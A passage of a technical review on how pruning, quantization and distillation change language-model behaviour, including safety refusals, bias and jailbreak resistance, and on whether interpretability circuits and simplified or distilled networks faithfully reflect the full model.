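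Some flips, or changed decisions, are not caused by compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counted how many decisions changed after a restart, a different batch of inputs or a switch of software, and subtracted that number from the effect of quantization. Without such a baseline, a flip rate of one or two percent is hard to interpret. But even flips from software noise count as disagreement when someone uses one model's answers to predict another's.

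### Performance and reliability

Multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what language models do. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) evaluated seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with further tests on models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The paper scored performance separately from reliability, which covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. A score of 100 means the compressed model did as well as the full one.

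Two of the methods prune without retraining. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input on sample text, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. Three methods quantize, and two distil a smaller student from a pruned version of the model. The table gives selected results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two middle columns show safety results, measured by how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

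| Version | Knowledge kept | GSM8K accuracy | Misuse refused | Jailbreaks resisted | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 76.8% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 19.5% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 100.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 85.5 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 87.1% | 100.9 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 73.3% | 87.1% | 77.9% | 98.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 71.6% | 88.7% | 37.0% | 84.4 |
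| Minitron-Width, distilled | 95.1 | 51.6% | 35.6% | 87.9% | 84.2 |

The model pruned with Wanda kept about 84% of its knowledge score but lost three quarters of its accuracy on GSM8K. Von Rad and colleagues call this a knowledge bias and find it in most pruned and distilled models. This may be partly because small errors have more chances to matter in a long calculation. The format of the tests also contributes. On MMLU, pruning with Wanda lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the pruned model kept only 43% of the full model's advantage over guessing. GSM8K has no options to choose from, so a model that can no longer solve the problems scores near zero.

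The combined safety scores of the two pruned Llama models held up well, at slightly above 100, but each score is an average of three parts. In the model pruned with Wanda, refusal of harmful requests fell by nine percentage points, resistance to jailbreaks rose by four, and the score for not refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 57.0% to 61.5%. A model that refuses less often will do worse on the first test and better on the third, so the average can hide a real change in behaviour.

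The jailbreak figures should be treated with caution because the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on only 8 of 13 sampled replies. Three differently pruned versions of Llama also have identical jailbreak scores of 90.97%, and three compressed versions of Qwen all score 35.00%. Such coincidences are unlikely with 1,300 prompts. The fall in refusals of harmful requests is better supported, because the judge agreed with human reviewers on all 13 replies sampled from that test.

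Safety also depended on the model. Wanda pruning left Qwen with 90.4% of its knowledge score but only 76.7% of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, truthfulness, robustness and ethics had rank correlations with performance of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlation was −0.04 for safety, 0.33 for privacy and 0.36 for fairness. With only 17 combinations, a correlation must reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between performance and privacy or fairness is still possible. The near-zero correlation for safety gives no reason to expect that a model that keeps its performance will also keep its safety.

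Distillation gave mixed results. The two Minitron students of Llama, each about half its size, kept over 92% of its knowledge but less than half of its ability to follow instructions. Both refused only about 36% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full model. Low-Rank Clone, a student of Qwen, kept 91% of the instruction-following score after training on a tenth as much text as the Minitron models. But accuracy on a harder mathematics test fell from 75.6% to 15.8%, and the student's safety score was 71.9. Its fairness score was 124, which makes it fairer than its teacher by this measure, but this is also a discrepancy for someone who wants to learn about the teacher from the student.

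### Bias and trustworthiness

Two more studies from 2026 tested social behaviour in greater detail. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked models 12,148 questions about texts that do not contain the answer. For example, a text might mention an older and a younger person, and the question might be which one is bad with computers. The correct response is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. They recorded how often each model chose the stereotypical answer. Random guessing among the three options would select it a third of the time. They asked every question five times, with some randomness in the answers.

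The table shows what happened when they removed half of the weights with Wanda.

| Model | Change in perplexity | Stereotypical answers, full | Stereotypical answers, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Mistral's perplexity hardly changed, but its stereotypical answers increased by more than 80%, to well above the level of guessing. The other two models had much larger changes in perplexity and almost none in bias. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the pruning methods that best preserve language ability are the most dangerous, because they hide the loss of safety. At this level of pruning, only one of the three models supports that conclusion. There is stronger evidence that perplexity did not predict the change in bias in any of them.

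They also followed individual questions. In five attempts at each question, the full Mistral model never gave a stereotypical answer to 8,632 of them. After pruning, it did so at least once on 41% of these, or about 3,500 questions. The figure was 7.9% for Phi and 1.3% for Gemma. Running the full model five more times would also produce a few new stereotypical answers by chance. That effect is probably small, since the figure was about 1% or less for all three models after the mildest pruning, which removed 10% of the weights.

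At 70% pruning, each model gave stereotypical answers to around half of the questions it had previously answered without bias. The overall rate of stereotypical answers was then 33% for Gemma, 38% for Phi and 41% for Mistral, not far from the rate expected from guessing. Much of this change could be because the models became generally worse at recognizing that the text gives no answer. Random pruning had a similar effect at lower levels of pruning, but it also damaged the models' language too badly for them to be deployed.

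Quantization also changes bias in ways that average scores don't show. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study by Hua, Lotfi and Chen of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the average bias scores moved by less than 2%. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the explanation that responses flip when the margin between the options is small.

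Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared pruned and quantized models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. They conclude that pruning generally harms trustworthiness and that quantization has little effect, especially on larger models. Storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights in four bits changed its overall score of 55.2% by less than half a point. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score of 59.5% by about two to six points, depending on the method.

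Individual scores changed much more than these overall scores. With the most restrictive form of Wanda pruning, Llama's ethics score fell from 81.3% to 59.6% and its robustness score from 71.6% to 47.3%, but its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%, so the average dropped by only 4.2 points. The rise in fairness may not mean the model became fairer. Von Rad and colleagues saw a similar rise on one fairness test and attribute it to the pruned models' weaker ability to follow instructions, since the test includes an instruction to prefer one social group over another.

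Lin and colleagues did not test whether models refuse harmful requests, so their favourable results for quantization do not contradict Kadadekar's finding that quantization can sharply lower refusal rates. They also distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion one, which raised the smaller model's trustworthiness score from 54.9% to 56.5%. The teacher scored 55.2%, so the student did not improve simply by matching its teacher. Further training on the same examples without a teacher might have helped as much.

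### Pruning that aims at safety

Most of these changes were side effects, but Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, deliberately removed weights that they linked to unsafe outputs. In Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. But the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general helpfulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. In a 23-billion-parameter model from the same family, unsafe responses fell from 15.8% to 3.8%.

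The pruned Mistral model is safer by design, so its low rate of unsafe responses does not carry over to the full model, whose rate is almost 20 times as high. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* that refusal behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights.

### Method, severity and retraining

Studies often describe a compressed model by how much of it remains, but models compressed by the same amount can perform very differently. Some graphics chips can run a model faster if two of every four neighbouring weights are removed, which leaves half of the weights, as ordinary 50% pruning does. Pruning Llama in this pattern with the Wanda method reduced its accuracy on GSM8K to 4.4% and its refusals of harmful requests to 59.5%. With ordinary 50% pruning by Wanda, the figures were 19.5% and 77.9%.

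The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much compression changes a model's answers. Dutta and colleagues applied two 8-bit methods to the language model Yi-34B. One changed 1.6% of the model's right answers on MMLU, and the other changed 36.4%. They ran the second method in different software, which may account for some of the gap.

The sample text that a pruning method uses to rank the weights also affects the pruned model's accuracy. When von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text with mathematics and science questions, a pruned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%. The new text included training examples from GSM8K itself, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of reasoning. Still, pruning the same full model to the same degree produced two networks with different results on at least 18% of the problems.

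For a given method, heavier compression generally causes more disagreement between the full and compressed models. As Dutta and colleagues pruned more weights with Wanda, flips rose steadily even while accuracy barely changed. Flips also rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Bias in Gemma, however, stayed level up to 50% pruning and was five times as high at 70%, so testing at one level doesn't show that the next is safe. Smaller models also tolerate less compression. On GSM8K, pruned models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept as little as 6% to 25% of their original performance.

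Retraining is the hardest factor to isolate. The image classifiers were trained further during or after pruning, while the language models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT were not. The larger losses in language models may therefore reflect the lack of retraining as much as the kind of model. Liebenwein and colleagues found that retraining on deliberately varied images allowed more pruning without loss, but this helps reliably only if developers can anticipate how the images will differ in use.

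Retraining can also restore some behaviours and not others. The Minitron-Width student had much more training after pruning than the Wanda version of Llama, and it solved 52% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 19% for the Wanda version. But it refused only 36% of harmful requests, while the Wanda version refused 78%. The two models also differ in which parts the developers removed, so this comparison is only suggestive. A controlled test would prune one model in one way and compare several kinds of retraining on all the behaviours of interest.

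### Reading the results in reverse

Nearly all these studies start from a full model and measure what compression changed. Applying findings about a compressed model to the full one goes in the opposite direction, but the measurements still apply because the rate of disagreement between two models is the same either way. That rate must be at least as large as the difference between their scores. On GSM8K, the full Llama model and its Wanda version must therefore differ in correctness on at least 57% of the problems. For harmful requests, the minimum is 51% between Llama and its Minitron-Width student, and about 22% between Mistral and the version that Si and colleagues made safer.

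In most of the examples, the compressed model does worse than the full one, so assuming the full model does equally badly gives a false alarm. A tester can easily check a suspected failure by running the full model on the same input. The more serious mistake is false reassurance, where the full model fails on an input that the compressed one handles correctly. Checking the compressed model's failures does not reveal these cases.

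Flips show that a full model can fail where its compressed version succeeds, even when compression seems to do little damage. In the example with 1,000 questions, the full model gives 400 wrong answers and the compressed model 403. If a tester reruns the full model on those 403 questions, it fails on 373. Its other 27 failures are on questions that the compressed model answers correctly. The tester would miss a much larger share of failures with the two Mistral models. If each gives one response to every harmful request, rerunning the full model on the requests that the pruned model answered unsafely would reveal at most about one in 20 of the full model's unsafe responses. To find the rest, the tester would have to run the full model on the requests that the pruned model handled safely.

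## Circuits and simplified versions of a trained network

Two networks can compute the same outputs differently, so interpretability researchers also study the computation itself by looking for the circuit behind a particular behaviour. A circuit is part of the full network and uses the same weights, but researchers test it by disabling everything outside it. They are therefore running a reduced network, and their findings may not hold for the full one.

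### Finding a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example. It traces how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. In "Mary and John reached the shop, and John handed a drink to", for example, the correct next word is "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

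GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. To find the ones that matter for this task, Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sentences with three unrelated names, where no repeated name indicates the answer. Then, on the normal sentence, they replaced one head's output with its output from the altered sentence, but only along chosen paths to later components. A large fall in the logit difference meant the path carried relevant information. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce the attention paid to "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

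This search is slow by hand, so researchers have automated it. One algorithm, ACDC, tests the edges (connections between components) one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with the signal from an altered prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output probabilities change by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once. Both methods are forms of pruning, but they are designed to preserve one behaviour instead of overall accuracy.

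### Running the circuit alone

The simplest way to disable, or ablate, a component is to set its output to zero. But later components may depend on its usual level. If an output varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero lowers the signal that later components receive by about 5. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5, which removes only the variation. This is the same as pruning the component and adding a constant in its place. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on an altered prompt, so every test needs new values from the full network.

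Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation only to attention heads and left the MLPs, the model's blocks of ordinary neurons, in place. The model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were disabled. The 26 heads therefore help explain what attention does in this task, but they could not replace GPT-2 on their own.

Two scores summarize such tests. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full network, m(C) the value when only the circuit is intact, m(C̄) the value when only the rest is intact, and m(∅) the value with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

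faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because a high one means the rest of the network can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

Suppose two separate pathways contribute 3.8 and 3.6 to the logit difference, later layers cap the total at 4, and the logit difference is 0 when everything is ablated. A researcher who identifies only the first pathway as the circuit measures a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. But the completeness is 3.6/4, or 0.9, so disabling the circuit to stop a harmful behaviour would leave 90% of the logit difference.

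### How the ablation affects the score

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads. It fell when they used resampling or ablated heads at every word instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specifies edges at particular positions, gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

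The result also depends on whether you average the logit differences before dividing or divide first and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 80%, while the average of the separate ratios, 50% and 200%, is 125%. You can't tell from either number that the circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. Miller and colleagues found that, on real prompts, the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points.

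Miller and colleagues also show that different ablations can correctly identify different circuits. One of their test models is a tiny transformer whose weights are known to implement a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the information and the program fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. An earlier comparison of three search methods used resampling to find circuits but judged them against the circuit required under zero ablation, so all three methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, each method recovered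 the circuit perfectly.

### Circuit size and the MIB benchmark

A circuit that includes the whole network has a faithfulness of 1, so a comparison of search methods has to take circuit size into account. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A method's score is the area between its curve of faithfulness against size and a constant faithfulness of 1, so a method whose circuits match the model at every size scores 0. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

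The table gives some of the results. Lower scores are better, and the last column uses the harder of two sets of school science questions.

| Search method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, substituted values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
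| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

The benchmark evaluates every circuit with substituted values, which favours methods that use such values to find circuits. Measuring each edge's exact effect worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

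A low score is weak evidence that a method's smallest circuits match the model, and people can analyse only small circuits in detail. If circuits with fewer than 3% of the edges recovered none of the model's behaviour and larger ones matched it perfectly, the score would be only 0.03, as good as most of the best results for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the names task. The best method ranked a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

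Adding edges can make a circuit look worse. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, it was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits. Such extreme values mostly occur when the full model responds almost identically to the normal and altered prompts, because the score divides by the difference between those two responses. If that difference is 0.001 in the full model and 0.081 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 80, although the gap is only 0.08. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this kind of variation mostly harmless.

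### Different inputs, different circuits

Wu and colleagues are more concerned about wording. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts built from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group but almost no shared edges between them. They found a similar dependence on templates in a second model and on two other tasks, and training models to have few nonzero weights did not clearly remove it. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

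Faithfulness scores also change when researchers test a circuit on new kinds of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching on sentences that mention two people to find a GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the edges. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.07 on sentences that mention two people and −0.62 on sentences that mention three.

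But circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C, and varied only how common the words were. They drew the words from one of four frequency ranges or from all four mixed, and ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions. With five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

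In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency range shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for pairs from different ranges. Only 21% to 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three runs for the same range. Yet the circuits were about 88% accurate on words from their own range and 86% on words from the others. In the four larger models, the edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

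Redundancy explains how this can happen. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can delete either one but must then keep the other. A small difference in the data can determine which edge it tests or deletes first, so two runs can produce different circuits from one mechanism. Finding one sufficient set of edges does not show that it is the only one, just as random subsets of weights can work equally well in fine-tuning. Testing whether a circuit is necessary doesn't solve the problem. Disabling any one of 69 circuits reduced accuracy to zero, and disabling any one of the other six left it below 0.5%, probably because all the circuits share some essential edges.

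The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. To check that their method could detect real differences, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in those models differed in both structure and function.

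Wu and colleagues changed the structure of the sentences and found almost no overlap between the circuits, so the circuits may reflect real differences in computation. When they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model toward plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the lack of shared edges, but it is a single case. Testing each circuit on the inputs that produced the other would settle such questions.

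The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues also depended on what they ablated and how. In the largest model, disabling all edges except those common to all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy. Many studies use a more lenient test, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The ablation method mattered almost as much. With resampling, the full circuits in the four larger models were 88% to 96% accurate, while mean ablation gave 14% to 68% across all five models. With zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models performed at about chance.

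### Self-repair

Ablation is also hard to interpret because other components can compensate for a disabled one. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, heads that normally do little to copy the name but take over when the main name movers are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts, with one layer having a larger effect on the output after another is knocked out. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that compensation also occurs for individual heads and across the full range of text used in pretraining, though it is imperfect and noisy and varies from head to head.

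Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and disabling it makes the backups add 2 more than before. The measured loss is only 1. A researcher who keeps only components with a measured effect of at least 1.5 would leave out the head that contributes most to the logit difference in the intact network. Leaving out the backups because they are normally inactive is also a mistake. The circuit could then be highly faithful but wrongly predict the effect of disabling the main heads in the full network. In this example, it would predict a loss of 3 instead of 1.

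Self-repair is puzzling because nobody disables components during ordinary training, so it is not obvious why training would produce it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some later components already oppose an earlier one in the intact network, so weakening the earlier component's signal also weakens the opposition. This would look like repair without anything having to switch on.

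They tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They found that the contribution E of a later component approximately follows a straight line,

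E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the strength of the connection. If a = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact network and +0.5 when λ = 0. If removing the core's signal would otherwise lower the verdict score by 4, this change of 1.5 reduces the loss to 2.5.

Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which produces apparent repair, and positive in the other 16. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well. In GPT-2's names circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

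If this account is right, researchers can predict much of the compensation by measuring γ with small changes to the signal. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights link them to words for truth or falsity. The straight line also holds only within the normal range of the signal. The account may not explain the noisier self-repair in ordinary text.

### Simplified attention on unfamiliar inputs

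After finding a component, researchers often simplify its activity to understand what it does, for example by reducing vectors with dozens of dimensions to two and plotting them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) checked whether such simplifications preserve the network's behaviour. They put the simplified activity back into the network and compared its answers with those of the original.

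Their first networks were two-layer transformers that learned to close brackets. The 200,000 training sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second layer does this by comparing a query vector for the current position with key vectors for earlier positions and attending most to the best match.

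Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in two ways, both based on 1,000 training sequences. One kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. The other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They also simplified the attention, without using any data, by giving all of it to the position with the highest score instead of spreading it over several.

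The full networks were perfect on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than in training. Simplified networks reduced to four dimensions gave almost exactly the same answers as the originals on familiar patterns, but often gave different answers on unfamiliar ones, where the originals were still right. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. On deeper sequences, a version with eight dimensions got many cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

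The strongest directions seem to record coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is enough to tell apart open brackets at depths 3 and 4, but not at depths 3 and 5. Simple sequences need the finer information less often, so tests on them don't reveal that it is missing.

Directions with little variation can matter as much as the strongest ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the two strongest directions in its last hidden layer reflected almost only the easy feature. Suppose the easy feature moves the activity by 3 in either direction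 and the hard one by 0.3. Their variances are 9 and 0.09, so a simplification could keep 99% of the variation and completely lose the answer for the hard feature.

The simplification that used no data, which gave all the attention to one position, had the opposite effect. It reproduced the original's answers on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In many of the cases where they differed, the original gave the most attention to the correct bracket but too much to others. For example, it might give 40% to the correct round bracket and 25% to each of two square brackets. The square brackets then have more attention in total, and the network may choose the wrong type. Giving all the attention to the bracket that already had the most corrects the error, so tests of the simplified network would miss a real failure of the original.

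Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one head at a time by reducing its dimensions, and compared the simplified networks with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. They showed no such gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

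The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head behaved like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. A researcher who studied only the simplified head would underestimate how well the full network can copy in a new language.

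All these networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit might have a larger effect than simplifying one head. Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs could reduce the gaps, but it would not help with important features that remain weak in the network's activity.

### Findings that survive in the full network

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) examined the image classifier ResNet-50 using network dissection. This method compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the pixels people have labelled with a concept, such as an object, a texture or a colour. If the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two regions cover, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

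Frankle and Bau repeatedly pruned the network and retrained it from weights saved early in training. The number of concept detectors among 2,048 units in the later layers stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, and began to fall only when accuracy did. The number of different concepts they detected followed the same pattern.

Findings about individual units were less stable. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of these detected the same one as before, so only about 56% of the original detectors kept their concept. If the pruned network has about as many detectors as the full one, more than 40% of claims about which concept a unit detects in the pruned network would be wrong about the full network. Frankle and Bau suggest that lighter fine-tuning might preserve more of the detectors, because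 retraining from an early point gives units more chance to change.

Pruning may also be unnecessary for finding small circuits. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 such neurons. Earlier studies had mostly examined each MLP's output, which mixes the signals of its neurons. Using the individual neurons instead gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. With an improved way of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement.

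The completeness score rules out a second pathway through the other MLP neurons that could produce the behaviour on these sentences. But the attention heads remain active in this test. The sentences also come from four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs each, so other wordings might use other neurons.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They identified 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then multiplied each group's activity by a constant and left the rest of the model running. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

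For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Because this experiment changes the full network directly, the conclusion that the neuron affects the answer does not depend on whether findings about a simplified network hold for the full one.

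## Distilled students and weight-sparse models as substitutes

Distilled students and models trained with mostly zero weights are trained separately from the full network, so neuron 17 in one of them need not correspond to anything in the full network. Researchers therefore can't check a finding about such a model by changing the same component in the full network, as they can with a circuit, which uses the full network's own weights. These models can substitute for the full network only to the extent that training has made them match it.

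### What the distillation loss rewards

In distillation, the teacher and the student both turn their scores z into probabilities with a softmax function that includes a temperature τ:

pⱼ(τ) = e^(zⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ/τ).

Suppose the teacher gives three classes the scores 6, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%, which carry little more information than a label. At τ = 4 they are 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, so the student also learns which wrong class the teacher scores higher.

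Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the student's loss as

L = α L_labels + (1 − α) L_match, where L_match = −τ² Σⱼ pⱼᵗ(τ) log pⱼˢ(τ).

Here pᵗ and pˢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, L_labels is the usual loss on the correct labels, and α sets how much those labels count. L_match is lowest when pˢ equals pᵗ. At very high temperatures, L_match behaves like a squared difference between the two networks' scores, so every class counts equally, however unlikely.

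This loss rewards similar probabilities, but a student with similar probabilities can still choose a different class from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two classes 51% and 49%. At τ = 1, a student that gives them 49% and 51% chooses the other class, but its loss is only 0.0008 above the lowest possible value. A student that gives them 99% and 1% chooses the teacher's class, but its loss is 1.57 above the lowest possible value. The loss also does not measure how the student computes its outputs, and it is calculated only on the inputs used for distillation.

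### How often students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which teacher and student predict the same class. They set α to zero in their main experiments, so the student was trained only to match the teacher. In many of these experiments the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it would have matched perfectly with the teacher's weights.

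Distillation worked well in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network trained on 200 MNIST digits to an accuracy of about 85%. It was distilled into a student with the same architecture, using the full training set and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the two networks agreed on over 99% of the test digits, including most of those the teacher got wrong.

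A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 was much harder to copy. Its agreement with a student of the same architecture stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the distillation data. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only by disagreeing with it, so closer agreement can lower the student's accuracy.

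When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, closer agreement with it did slightly improve the student's accuracy. But with an ensemble of five, the kinds of distillation data that produced the most accurate students did not produce the highest agreement, which was 86%.

The results on two other tasks were similar:

| Task | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
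|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Film reviews | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The single ImageNet teacher and its student have nearly equal accuracy but disagree on 14.5% of images. Evci and colleagues found that two ResNet-50 networks trained and pruned separately disagreed on 16.2%. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that distillation brought the student only a little closer to its teacher than an unrelated network would have been. By the e + d bound, the teacher could have a violation rate of up to 14.5% even if the student's were zero.

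Stanton and colleagues also ran a control, because two accurate networks often agree just by both being right. They distilled students from a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the measured agreement therefore reflects general accuracy and is weak evidence of what a student learned from its particular teacher.

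### Why students fall short

Lack of capacity can't explain the gap between identical networks, and it explains little of the gap with ensembles, since doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. More varied distillation images helped only slightly, as did images that the teacher had not trained on. This suggests that little of the gap arises because a student can match the teacher on all the distillation images and still differ elsewhere.

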